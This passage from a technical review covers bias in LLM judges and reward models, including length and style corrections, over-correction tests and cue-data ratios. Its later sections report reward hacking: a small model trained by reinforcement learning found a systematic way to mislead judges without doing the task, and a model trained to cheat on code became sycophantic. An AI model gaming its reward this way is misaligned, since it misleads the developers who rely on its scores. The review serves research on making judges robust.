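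The 8B detector raised the accuracy of eight older judges, all models from 2024, by an average of 37.2 points on length, 9.9 on majority opinion and 8.5 on emotional tone. Its written analysis helped more than simply reporting whether it had found bias. On the length test, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 71.6% to 76.4% when it was given only that finding, and to 91.2% when it was given the analysis.

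However, a judge can pass the length test by always choosing the shorter answer, because the right answer is a bare number and the wrong one is a full worked solution. A version of the detector trained only on the labels, without the analyses, learned to favour the shorter answer, and the full detector may have done so too. With the full detector's help, Llama-3.1-8B chose the right answer in 92.0% of cases when that answer was a bare number, but it chose the right answer both with and without working in only 44.0% of cases. Either the analyses favoured short answers, or the detector solved the problem and passed the solution on to the judge.

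Newer judges need less correction. On the same length test, Llama-3.1-70B was right in 56.2% of cases without correction, compared with 94.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. The detector transferred poorly to the three newer judges Yin and colleagues tested. On the three cues outside its training, it did worse than no correction in five of nine cases, all involving confidence or formatting, though it helped with authority on all three judges.

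The detector also made all three models less consistent on order, which it was trained on, so unfamiliar cues can't be the whole explanation. Gemma's consistency fell from 83.7% to 60.4%. One possible reason is that the detector learned from the mistakes of older judges, which newer ones may not share. Retraining it on newer judges and cues would probably help, but self-critique beat it in 20 of the 21 combinations. The detector therefore makes most sense for a weak judge with a known fault. It adds 6.6 seconds and about a quarter of a cent to each verdict.

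### A helper that describes the style

Ji and colleagues also leave the judge unchanged, but their helper, SciStyleExtractor, runs before the verdict. It classifies the style of a scientific idea, estimates how far the writing departs from neutral presentation, and generates an instruction for the judge. For a padded proposal, it might label the style as verbose and instruct the judge not to reward the elaboration.

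The helper is a version of Qwen3.5-4B trained on 2,000 pairs. It first learns to imitate good style descriptions. In a further stage, the judge scores an idea once with an ideal description and once with the helper's, and training reduces the difference between the two sets of probabilities:

loss = Σ *P*_ideal(*y*) log [*P*_ideal(*y*) / *P*_helper(*y*)]

where the sum runs over the judge's possible outputs *y*. The loss is zero when the helper's description leads the judge to the same scores as the ideal one.

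Across four general models, the average win rate of strong, plain ideas in crossed pairs rose from 0.554 to 0.899. The table averages each judge's results over the three amounts of background literature it received.

| Judge | Win rate on crossed pairs | Substance recognition | Style bias index (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.90 → 0.95 | 0.80 → 0.89 | 0.64 → 0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.12 → 0.94 | 0.14 → 0.57 | 0.98 → 0.62 |
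| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.57 → 0.87 | 0.46 → 0.88 | 0.28 → 0.51 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.63 → 0.83 | 0.62 → 0.69 | 0.37 → 0.49 |

About 60% of the rise comes from Llama-3.1-8B, an old and weak judge. Without that judge, the average rises from 0.70 to 0.88, which is still a useful gain. The helper also made the two largest judges more sensitive to changes in style alone.

Some of the improvement may be over-correction, with the judge partly learning to mark down persuasive language. With the helper, Llama-3.1-8B chose the strong idea in 94% of crossed pairs but recognised better substance in only 57% of the pairs designed to test that. The problem was clearer when an untrained language model wrote the style descriptions. Qwen3.5-4B then chose the strong idea in every crossed pair, but its substance recognition fell from 0.80 to 0.50 and its style bias index doubled to 1.28.

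The helper appears to have been trained and tested on the same kinds of style. Ji and colleagues describe a single list of styles and report no test on styles or ideas held out of training, so the 0.899 figure is best read as an estimate for styles used in training. The list also includes "hollow" and "flawed" variants, labels that describe substance rather than style. If the helper learned to recognise those too, its description could indicate to the judge which idea was weaker.

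Asking the judges to consider the influence of style before scoring was less effective than using a trained helper, raising the average win rate only to 0.571. It helped Qwen3.5-27B considerably but made Qwen3.5-4B and DeepSeek-V3.2 worse. The prompt helped less than a warning did on Yin and colleagues' factual questions, perhaps because scientific ideas have no answer key. A trained helper could be worth the effort for an organisation that scores many documents of one kind and can collect examples of the styles that mislead its judge.

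### Removing the effect of length from the results

When the aim is to rank models, a developer can leave the verdicts as they are and correct the totals. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, did this for a benchmark in which a judge compares each model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. They fitted a formula that predicts the judge's verdicts:

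P(model wins) = σ(*q* + *φL* + *d*)

Here *q* is the model's advantage over the baseline, *d* accounts for the difficulty of the instruction, and *L* measures how much longer the model's answer is than the baseline's. *L* is the tanh of the difference in length divided by its standard deviation. The tanh function keeps *L* between −1 and 1, so very large differences count for little more than large ones. The coefficient *φ* is the effect of length on the verdict. Setting *L* to zero in the fitted formula estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

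Suppose a new model answers 1,000 questions, and ignore difficulty. On 800 of them its answer is longer, with *L* = 0.8, and it wins 73% of the time. On the other 200 its answer is shorter, with *L* = −0.4, and it wins 45%. Its overall win rate is 67%. Reversing σ turns 73% into 0.99 and 45% into −0.20, so

*q* + 0.8*φ* = 0.99

*q* − 0.4*φ* = −0.20

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives *φ* = 0.99, and then *q* = 0.20. When *L* is zero, the win rate is σ(0.20), or 55%. According to the formula, most of the model's lead came from length.

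The correction made the benchmark much harder to manipulate. When Dubois and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo, which was also the baseline, for as much detail as possible, its win rate rose from 50% to 64.3%. When they asked it to be concise, the rate fell to 22.9%. After the correction, these win rates were 51.6% and 41.9%. The correlation between the benchmark's ranking of 38 models and Chatbot Arena's also rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The closer match is encouraging, but Chatbot Arena's ranking came from people's votes, which may also favour length.

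The main limitation is that the formula corrects for length regardless of why longer answers win. Suppose the new model's longer answers were better because they contained useful working. The win rates could still be 73% and 45%, and the correction would still reduce 67% to 55%, understating the model's quality. When substance and length are correlated, correcting for length also removes some of the effect of substance.

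The same confusion can raise a bad model's score. Dubois and colleagues cut a set of GPT-4 answers to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was only 3.7%, but the formula treated the losses as an effect of shortness and raised the rate to 25.9%. Adding a penalty for large values of *φ* brought this down to 12.2%.

Controlled rewrites could reduce the problem by measuring the effect of length separately. Suppose double rewriting, the method Reber and colleagues use to isolate a cue, gave a coefficient of 0.4 for length alone instead of 0.99. The developer could then subtract only 0.4*L* before converting back to win rates. The 73% would become 66%, the 45% would become 49%, and the overall rate would be 63%. Controlled rewrites take more work than fitting a formula to existing verdicts.

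A developer also can't tell from the corrected totals which individual verdicts were wrong. For a reward model, the developer could subtract the estimated effect of length from each score before using it in training. Dubois and colleagues suggest this but leave it to future work. An error in the estimate would matter more in training, since the model being trained could learn to exploit it.

### How leaderboards use the correction

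Chatbot Arena adopted a similar method for its human votes in August 2024. It added four features to the Bradley-Terry model: answer length and the numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. It measures the difference in length as a share of the two answers' combined length, so a 20-token gap counts as 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens but 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40. Length had by far the largest effect of the four. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. In 2025 the site extended the method to emoji and emotional tone.

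The site, now called Arena, still uses the approach. Arena's *FAQ* gives style control as a reason for using the Bradley-Terry model, which can easily include extra features. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records two more features added in May 2026, after the site began turning some ordinary chats into comparisons between two models. One controls for voters' preference for the answer on the left in these comparisons, and the other for the advantage of models from the same company as the model used earlier in the conversation. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that controls for length, formatting and how long an answer takes to load.

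A correction that suits one kind of task may not suit another. In August 2025, Arena noticed that style affected votes on search answers and ordinary chat differently. It returned the search leaderboard to the plain Bradley-Terry formula while it studied the difference.

Arena now also applies its ranking method to an LLM judge's votes. Since July 2026, its AutoEval system has used a reward model trained on millions of human comparisons to generate votes on new models before enough people have voted. Arena reports a correlation above 0.98 between the resulting rankings and those from live votes.

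AutoEval combines the reward model's votes on the new model with human votes on the others. If the calculation includes style control, the size of the correction will therefore depend mostly on how much people like length and formatting. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models can prefer these more strongly than the people whose choices they learned from. If AutoEval's reward model does, the correction will be too small, and a wordy new model will rank too high until enough human votes arrive. The close match with live rankings suggests this hasn't been a large problem so far.

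## Checking the trained judge

A judge's bias sensitivity rate can fall because the judge has learned to penalise polish, has become worse at judging ordinary answers, or has improved only on the cues, questions and kinds of answer it saw in training. A developer can't detect any of these failures from the rate alone, so each needs a separate test.

### Over-correction

Zhou and colleagues' trained judges were 5 to 6.5 points more accurate with a misleading cue than without one. The judges may have learned to treat the cue as a sign of a wrong answer, but this is an inference from the figures that Zhou and colleagues don't make.

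The table also includes the wrong verdicts that the cue corrected, which the bias sensitivity rate leaves out. Their share is a rough estimate based on the accuracy figures.

| Judge | Training | Right verdicts that became wrong | Wrong verdicts that became right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning judge, Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary | 21% | 26% |
| | With cue examples | 11% | 47% |
| Reward model, Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary | 33% | 24% |
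| | With cue examples | 12% | 58% |
| Reward model, Llama-3.1-8B | Ordinary | 31% | 25% |
| | With cue examples | 9% | 60% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No judge training | 10% | 40% |

After the judges were trained on cue examples, adding a cue to the weaker answer corrected about half or more of their mistakes, as one would expect if they were marking answers down for containing the cue. The contrastive loss isn't responsible, because a reward model trained with the same loss but no cue examples scored 74.3% without the cue and only 58.4% with it.

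The rival explanation is that Gemini's filter left easier pairs, since it kept rewritten pairs with a recognisable winner even if the original pair was a close call or had a doubtful label. Claude's results support this explanation, because 40% of its mistakes also disappeared even though nobody had trained it against these cues in particular.

Two PhD students read 100 of the rewritten test pairs and found that the better answer was still better in 97 of them. This doesn't show which explanation is right, because the students weren't asked whether the gap between the answers had widened, and they could see which answer the original label favoured. Both explanations are probably partly right, since the trained reward models corrected more of their mistakes than Claude did.

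The deciding test reverses the rewriting, so that the better answer has the cue and the weaker one doesn't. If the rewriter and filter make pairs easier to judge, using the same ones should affect both sets about equally. If the reasoning judge scored 77% on both sets, it would be ignoring the cue. If it scored 77% on the first set and 65% on the second, it would be penalizing answers that have the cue.

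RM-Bench already contains both kinds of comparison, and it has revealed over-correction. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) uses it to compare three ways of correcting a reward model without retraining it. The first subtracts a fixed penalty for each character. The second estimates how scores usually vary with length and subtracts that estimate. The third, which the paper introduces, finds neurons whose activity tracks length or another surface cue and holds them at a typical value. The table gives accuracy in percent. The better answer is the more polished one in easy comparisons and the plainer one in hard comparisons.

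| Reward model | Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM (2B) | None | 86.7 | 71.5 | 45.7 | 68.0 |
| | Fixed length penalty | 84.0 | 71.6 | 51.3 | 68.9 |
| | Estimated length effect | 69.5 | 70.2 | 67.0 | 68.9 |
| | Neuron editing | 86.2 | 71.9 | 47.6 | 68.6 |
| FsfairX (7B) | None | 88.4 | 75.7 | 49.8 | 71.3 |
| | Fixed length penalty | 82.4 | 77.1 | 59.6 | 73.0 |
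| | Estimated length effect | 59.6 | 74.1 | 80.1 | 71.3 |
| | Neuron editing | 89.0 | 75.7 | 49.0 | 71.2 |

A judge that ignores style should be about equally accurate in all three kinds of comparison. Subtracting the estimated length effect brought GRM close to this but over-corrected FsfairX, which then did 20 points worse when the better answer was the polished one. FsfairX's overall accuracy stayed at 71.3%, so that figure did not show the reversal. On RewardBench, the method raised FsfairX's accuracy from 86.7% to 90.1%, so a developer who used only that benchmark would have chosen the setting that over-corrects.

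Shinoda and colleagues present neuron editing as a way to avoid this trade-off. On RM-Bench it did so mainly because it had little effect. Accuracy on hard comparisons rose by 1.9 points for GRM and fell by 0.8 points for FsfairX.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) reports the same failure, finding that efforts to reduce length bias can leave a reward model preferring concise wrong answers to correct ones. It recommends checking that accuracy on concise correct answers holds steady while the gap between concise and verbose ones closes. Bharadwaj and colleagues themselves attribute the increased disagreement with people on lists and sycophancy to over-correction.

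*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that people often prefer fuller explanations, which tend to be longer, and sometimes ask for a long answer. A judge should prefer the longer answer in such cases, so a test that aims for zero effect needs pairs from tasks where the cue being tested is irrelevant.

If the judge over-corrects on the test, the remedy is to put the cue on both good and bad answers in the training data and to add tie pairs.

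### Ignoring substance along with the cue

A judge can also learn to ignore too much. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) studied this with prompts rather than training. The cue was the display of sources, such as citation markers, source titles and quoted snippets, and it strongly swayed current models. When two answers had the same content, GPT-5.5 chose the one with citations 85.8% of the time on questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several documents. Making an answer longer didn't account for the effect, but adding source titles alone had a strong effect.

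The team then made the instructions against citations progressively stricter and tested them on several kinds of answer pairs. The most revealing set had 100 pairs in which both answers reach the correct conclusion, but the plain answer gives the full chain of evidence while the one with citations omits or weakens a necessary step. Two people independently preferred the plain answer in 91 of these pairs.

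The judges began to call draws when the prompt warned them more strictly about citations, although a stricter warning should help the plain answer if it has any effect. With a prompt that put correctness first, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the better answer in 71.5% of cases and DeepSeek V4-Flash in 79.0%, and nearly all the other verdicts were draws. With the strictest prompt, both models chose it in only 11% to 15% of cases, and GPT-5.5 in 2%. That result was almost inevitable because the strictest prompt demanded draws. The smaller loss with the correctness-first prompt is more informative, because a developer might well write that instruction.

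Pairs with one right and one wrong answer would not have exposed the problem. On those, the judges stayed at or above 93% accuracy, including on pairs where the correct answer was the one with citations. The judges had stopped giving credit for the quality of the evidence, which the prompt had grouped with its presentation, but they had not learned to distrust citations.

A prompt that told judges to assess quality but ignore citations worked much better. On a second set of 50 pairs of answers to financial questions, GPT-5.5, Claude and DeepSeek chose the better answer at least 88% of the time with this prompt or a milder one. With the correctness-first prompt, DeepSeek chose the better answer 46% of the time.

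Zhao, Wang and Chen also tried a two-step procedure. The first call turns each answer into a record of its conclusion, its chain of evidence and any unsupported claims, leaving out the citations. The second compares the records. With this procedure, the three commercial models chose the better answer in 97% to 100% of cases, at more than five times the usual cost. Since the record notes any missing evidence, much of the judging may happen in the first call.

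A trained judge could make the same mistake. If most training pairs with citations are ties, it may learn to call a tie whenever an answer has citations. A natural precaution is to include substance pairs in which both answers reach the same correct conclusion but one lacks a step, and to put the citations sometimes on the better answer and sometimes on the weaker one. Nobody seems to have tested this.

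### How much cue data to use

Training on cues can also reduce a judge's general skill. Zhou and colleagues tested this by varying the proportion of cue examples in the training data. The table shows results for their reasoning judge, built on Qwen2.5-7B. RMB is another general benchmark for judges, and all figures are percentages.

| Cue examples : ordinary examples | Bias sensitivity rate | RewardBench | JudgeBench | RMB | RM-Bench |
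|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 : 4 | 20.7 | 80.4 | 53.4 | 61.6 | 61.8 |
| 1 : 4 | 10.8 | 79.7 | 49.7 | 60.7 | 59.3 |
| 2 : 4 | 15.1 | 75.0 | 48.3 | 59.7 | 59.5 |
| 3 : 4 | 11.1 | 72.3 | 51.7 | 57.3 | 58.2 |
| 4 : 4 | 11.9 | 75.2 | 48.0 | 53.2 | 56.5 |

Training on one part cue data to four parts ordinary data roughly halved the bias sensitivity rate. Adding more cue data brought no further benefit, while accuracy on RMB fell steadily, by 8.4 points in all. Zhou and colleagues suggest that too many cue examples weaken what the judge learns about quality and make it focus too much on the cues.

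The team had the judge compare each pair in both orders and counted a pair as correct only if it was right both times. Random guessing would score 25% under this rule, so a score near 50% doesn't mean the judge was guessing. The rule also means that some of the decline could come from less consistent verdicts rather than poorer recognition of quality. Differences of a few points may be noise, because the figures move unevenly. For example, the bias sensitivity rate was higher at 2 : 4 than at 1 : 4.

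The reward model was less affected. Zhou and colleagues varied how many polished wrong answers accompanied each ordinary rejected one:

| Polished wrong answers : ordinary rejected answers | Bias sensitivity rate | RewardBench | JudgeBench | RMB | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 : 1 | 30.4 | 87.4 | 62.3 | 72.6 | 67.5 |
| 1 : 1 | 12.2 | 90.6 | 58.3 | 71.6 | 71.3 |
| 4 : 1 | 11.3 | 89.1 | 57.1 | 71.3 | 70.0 |

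Here too, the first step brought nearly all the benefit. The first polished answer even improved accuracy on RewardBench and RM-Bench, but accuracy on JudgeBench, which has the hardest questions, fell by 4 points and then by another 1.2. Averaging the four benchmarks would hide this drop, because the average barely changed.

The sensible approach is to start with a small share of cue data and stop adding more once the bias sensitivity rate levels off. The best share could be below one part in five, since Zhou and colleagues didn't test a smaller one. It also depends on the base model and the quality of the examples.

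### New cues, questions and answer-writers

Researchers disagreed about whether matched examples teach a general lesson before anyone used them on LLM judges. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) found that edited examples didn't help a classifier on unfamiliar data any more than the same amount of ordinary data did, and in some tests made it less robust.

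*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) offered an explanation. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. If two children are eating a pizza, it follows that "the two children are eating something". Changing "eating" to "drinking" reverses the label. A classifier trained on many such edits can learn that only the verb matters, and then miss an edit that changes "two" to "three".

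Joshi and He also analysed a simple linear model. Suppose two features determine the label and the editors change only one of them. The other stays the same while the label flips, so it appears equally often with both labels and looks as irrelevant as a surface cue. They prove that the model can end up worse than one trained without edited examples, unless the edited features carry most of the useful signal.

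In their experiments, each classifier received 1,400 examples. One version had only ordinary examples, and each of the others had one kind of edit. The table shows percent accuracy on each kind of edit.

| Trained on | Word changes | Insertions | Phrase changes | Quantity changes | Negation | Deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
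| Word changes | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Insertions | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Phrase changes | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

Training on word changes improved accuracy on word changes but lowered it on every other kind of edit. Training on insertions lowered accuracy on negation by 14 points. Training on phrase changes, the broadest category, carried over best to other kinds of edit. The pattern was weaker on a second task, answering yes-or-no questions, where training on word changes beat ordinary training on all five kinds of edit. Training on more kinds of edit, with the amount of data held fixed, also led to better results on a different dataset.

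These were small classifiers, and the mathematics only partly applies to today's judges. It applies to a judge that passes or fails single answers, but not to a reward model trained on pairs, because a feature that both answers share cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. Training on a pair therefore neither strengthens the model's reliance on a quality that the edit left unchanged nor pushes that reliance towards zero. For reward models, narrow training data should more often fail to help than do harm.

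The same analysis is relevant to whether to train on the qualities of good answers or on listed surface cues. In the linear model, editing every feature that matters is enough to make the model ignore surface cues that nobody has named. This is attractive because people can always invent new ways to sound persuasive, while the qualities that make a particular answer good are easier to list. But the list of qualities must be complete, and this approach also depends on labelling examples individually. A reward model trained on pairs of answers also needs pairs labelled as ties, as in Crome, and a separate test on unlisted cues.

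*RewardExplainer* (2026) looked for cues in the judge's own preferences. It generated explanations for a reward model's scores on 50 pairs of answers, filtered them using rewritten answers, and grouped the remaining explanations into six likely shortcuts. It then trained reward models against such shortcuts. This could catch cues that a developer wouldn't think to list, but only if the judge already responds to them. The training pairs add the shortcut only to rejected answers, so training on them carries the usual risk of over-correction.

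The most direct test is to leave a cue out of training and see whether the judge still becomes less biased by it. Such evidence is scarce and not very encouraging. The separate bias detector did worse than no correction in five of nine such cases, and OffsetBias, which predates Zhou and colleagues' list of cues, only slightly reduced bias from the cues on that list.

Judges also have trouble with new answers and questions, even without an added cue. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three open models to choose between a right and a wrong solution to olympiad-style mathematics problems. They used two sets of answers, one from older models that solved 17% to 26% of the problems and one from newer models that solved 42% to 50%. They trained each model with three methods, which gave nine judges for each set.

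Judges mostly did best on the kind of answer they had trained on. All nine judges trained on older answers did worse on newer ones, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. Newer answers may be harder to judge, but that can't be the whole explanation, because eight of the nine judges trained on newer answers did worse on older ones.

Retraining on newer answers improved accuracy on those answers in every case, by 0.3 to 7.6 points, and usually reduced accuracy on older ones only slightly, if at all. For two of the three models, continuing to train the old judge worked nearly as well as training a new one from scratch. For the third, Llama-3.1-8B, it achieved only about half of the gain. When new models appear, a developer can therefore often update the existing judge instead of training a new one.

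Singh and colleagues tested judges on fresh answers to both training questions and new questions. Accuracy was lower on the new questions in 17 of 18 comparisons, by 2.1 to 10.2 points. A test that reuses training questions is therefore likely to overstate a judge's accuracy on new ones, even if all the answers are fresh.

The study measured correctness in mathematics, not whether a judge is swayed by polish. Answers from a new model can have a different style as well as better reasoning, so a judge trained against the stylistic cues of older models may struggle with both changes.

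### A checklist

Before relying on a trained judge, a developer should compare it with the untrained version on the following:

1. **All four kinds of pair.** For each cue, test aligned, crossed, substance and tie pairs, all from the same rewriter. Accuracy should be about equal on the first three when the cue is irrelevant, and neither the plain nor the polished answer should regularly win the ties. Include some substance pairs in which both answers reach the right conclusion but one lacks a step. With 500 pairs of a kind and accuracy near 80%, the margin of error is about 3.5 points. With 100 pairs it is about 8, which is too wide to detect most of the effects above.
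2. **Held-out cues.** Leave a whole family of cues out of training, then test on it. Holding out confident phrasing while training on invented citations is a weak test, because both make an answer sound authoritative. Holding out every cue to do with tone is stronger.
3. **General benchmarks.** Use several and look at each score separately, including at least one with hard questions. Check easy and hard comparisons separately wherever the benchmark allows it.
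4. **New answer-writers and questions.** Test on answers from models that supplied none of the training data, and on questions that the judge hasn't seen. Repeat this when a new model comes into use.
5. **Human spot checks.** Have people read a sample of the verdicts that changed after training, without telling them which verdict is the newer one. They should also read pairs on which automatic checkers disagree. When Zhou and colleagues had a second model repeat GPT-4o's checks of their training examples, the two disagreed on about one in six.

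## Using the trained judge to train another model

The checks in the last section all use existing answers. A model in training keeps writing new ones, and training makes it write more of whatever the judge scores highly. If the judge still overrates some kind of answer, the model may learn to write it, even though the checks didn't reveal the problem.

Suppose a trained judge ignores headings and praise but still overrates answers that claim to report an experiment. Suppose also that one in 1,000 answers to questions like the one about boiling water describes an experiment that never took place. A test with 500 answers has a 61% chance of containing no such answer, so the judge could easily pass. The harm from this fault depends on how the developer uses the judge.

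### From picking answers to reinforcement learning

The mildest way to use the judge is best-of-N sampling. The model writes N answers to a question, the judge scores them, and the user sees only the top one. The model's weights stay the same, so the judge can only choose among answers the model would have written anyway. The judge could pick an answer that cites an invented experiment in 0.4% of cases when N = 4, and in about 3% when N = 32.

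In direct preference optimization (DPO), the judge picks the better answer in each of a fixed set of pairs, and the model trains on those choices. This changes the model, so a fault in the judge can affect every answer the model writes afterwards. But the judge doesn't score new answers the model writes during training, so the model can't learn to exploit faults that the original pairs don't reveal. Some developers repeat the process with fresh answers, which brings it closer to reinforcement learning.

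Reinforcement learning is the most demanding use of the judge. A run of 200 steps with 512 answers per step produces 102,400 answers. At the starting rate, about 100 of them would contain an invented experiment, but each one that the judge scores highly makes others more likely. The model's answers also drift away from the kind the judge learned to grade. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes this drift as a predictable result of keeping the judge fixed while the model changes.

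### Reported gains from better judges

Chen and colleagues tested RightDiff, their judge that lists the differences between two answers before choosing one. They used DPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on preferences from several judges, then compared the resulting models on two benchmarks. The table gives win rates in percent. RubricRM is another judge that writes its own criteria.

| Source of preferences | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled |
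|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 51.3 | 33.5 | 36.2 |
| GPT-4o, scoring one answer at a time | 51.0 | 28.8 | 33.4 |
| Skywork reward model | 55.1 | 44.8 | 41.5 |
| RubricRM | 52.9 | 47.0 | 41.3 |
| RightDiff, 8B | 56.4 | 47.1 | 42.5 |

RightDiff gave the best result in every column, but its lead over the Skywork reward model was only 1.0 to 2.3 points, which could be chance. Chen and colleagues also conclude that RightDiff resists rewarding length, but the figures don't support this well, and RightDiff probably taught the model to write longer answers. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval rose by 13.6 points, but by only 6.3 after correction for length. The correction also lowered its win rate more than that of the model trained with Skywork (4.6 points against 3.3).

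Srivastava and colleagues tested Crome, their reward model trained on substance pairs and ties, with best-of-N sampling. Gemma-2-9B wrote N answers to each of 2,985 prompts, each reward model picked one, and GPT-4 compared the picks. With N = 4, Crome's pick beat that of RRM, the earlier method, in 28.0% of comparisons and lost in 14.1%. With N = 32, it won 45.5% and lost 22.0%. At every N, Crome won about two-thirds of the comparisons that weren't ties, and its lead grew because there were fewer ties. The two reward models probably picked the same answer less often when they had more to choose from.

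Language models judge Arena-Hard, AlpacaEval and the GPT-4 comparison, so a trained model's win rate could also rise if it became more persuasive without becoming more useful. Srivastava and colleagues' results on school mathematics problems are harder to explain this way, because each problem has a known answer. Crome chose correct answers more often than the other reward models did, for every number of candidate answers they tried. But choosing among 32 answers is a mild test of a reward model compared with reinforcement learning.

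### What happens under reinforcement learning

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, ran the most detailed test of judges under this pressure. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored answers from 0 to 9, and the team treated its scores as the true standard. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges on about 164,000 of these scores, then used each judge to train other small models by reinforcement learning. gpt-oss-120b took no part in the reinforcement learning, so its scores for the models' answers to 1,000 new questions could show whether a model was improving by the original standard or only by the small judge's.

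The non-reasoning judges learned to output a score directly. The reasoning judges first imitated the larger judge's written reasoning, then went through reinforcement learning with the reward

reward = 1 − (judge's score − larger judge's score)² / 81

A score that was three points off earned 0.89, and malformed output earned −1. This second stage helped mainly by making malformed output rare.

Most models trained against non-reasoning judges eventually scored close to the maximum of 9 with those judges. The larger judge's scores for the same models rose at first and then fell. Training against bigger judges delayed the fall and raised the peak, but even the 14B judge didn't prevent the fall. A penalty for moving away from the starting model didn't help at any of the four strengths the team tried, which matches what Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2023.

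The table compares how judges performed on a fixed test with what happened when the team trained models against them. Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha (similar to kappa) multiplied by 100.

| Small judge | Agreement with larger judge | Larger judge's scores late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, given criteria by the larger judge | 89.7 | Fell |
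| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Fell |
| 4B, reasoning, imitation first | 85.9 | Rose |
| 8B, reasoning, imitation first | 89.3 | Rose |

Agreement on the fixed test didn't predict the outcome. A developer relying on it would have chosen the 14B non-reasoning judge over the 4B reasoning judge.

Llama-3.1-8B, trained against the 4B reasoning judge, found a systematic way to mislead judges without doing what the user asked, so its rising scores were not evidence that reasoning judges had succeeded. The team inspected about a hundred answers and found that the model used this method consistently. Its scores had climbed slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then jumped. The larger judge's prompt already included a warning about answers designed to win a high score, and more specific warnings didn't fix the problem.

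The same strategy also misled a different judge. On Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 compares answers, the model scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%, but only 39.1% on hard prompts. A second version of Llama, trained against a reasoning judge that compares answers in pairs, scored 90.8% and 86.2% on the same two parts, close to OpenAI's o3. These figures include the benchmark's correction for style. Llama-3.1-8B is a small model from 2024, so a score near o3's should be suspicious in itself. The two Qwen models trained the same way scored lower on this benchmark.

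Imitating the larger judge's reasoning probably gave the small judges its weaknesses too, so a model that learned to exploit a small judge could also exploit the larger one. This explanation fits the result for reasoning judges trained without imitation, whose weaknesses the larger judge didn't share. It also implies that a second judge is a poor safeguard if it resembles the first.

Liu and colleagues didn't train their judges on matched pairs, so the experiment can't show how long a judge trained that way would stay reliable while another model is trained against it. But it does show that higher scores from a separate, stronger judge can be wrong in the same direction as the training scores. Reading a sample of answers at intervals takes few resources compared with a training run, and here it revealed what two strong judges had missed.

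### Finding the judge's weaknesses and retraining

Developers can also look for answers that the judge overrates before a model in training finds them. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, automated this for reward models:

1. Train an attacking model to write answers that the judge scores above average but a second reward model scores very low.
2. Pair each of these with an ordinary answer to the same question and label the ordinary one better.
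3. Add about 1,000 such pairs to the original preference data and train the judge again from scratch.
4. Attack the new judge and repeat.

The labels come from the disagreement between two reward models, so the method needs no new human labelling. To check the labels, four people compared 50 pairs for each of three leading reward models. They judged the reward model's preferred answer to be the worse one in 79% to 100% of cases. Many of the weaknesses were crude. For example, one reward model gave high scores to text without punctuation. Adversarial examples like these don't resemble fluent, confident wrong answers, so they supplement matched pairs rather than replace them.

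After two rounds, the attack no longer worked, and further rounds brought little benefit. Models trained against the hardened judge kept improving for two to three times as many steps as models trained against an ordinary one. In a controlled test with a known standard, however, their best quality was only slightly higher. The hardened judge helped mostly by delaying the point at which training went wrong, which gives a developer more time to stop.

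The method took 672 GPU-hours, three times the 224 needed for ordinary training. Using many more than 1,000 adversarial pairs made the results worse, perhaps because the pairs were too alike. Bukharin and colleagues also acknowledge that the attack misses any answer that both reward models overrate. If both were trained on data in which confident answers usually won, the attack would not reveal that they overrate confidence.

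A judge that withstands one attack may still be vulnerable to another. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) trained reward models and search-ranking models to resist several kinds of manipulation, and tested whether training against one kind protected against the others. Often it did not, but combining several kinds of training gave broader protection and improved ordinary accuracy. The combined training also reduced reward hacking when they used the reward models to train other models.

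In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) found better transfer with a different design. One model searches for weaknesses in a fixed reward model, while another, the auditor, learns to recognise exploitation from the reward model's internal representations. An auditor trained on one kind of task helped to suppress exploits on others. Exploitation also carried over between tasks, as a model trained to cheat on coding tasks became more sycophantic without being rewarded for sycophancy.

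### New exploits after retraining

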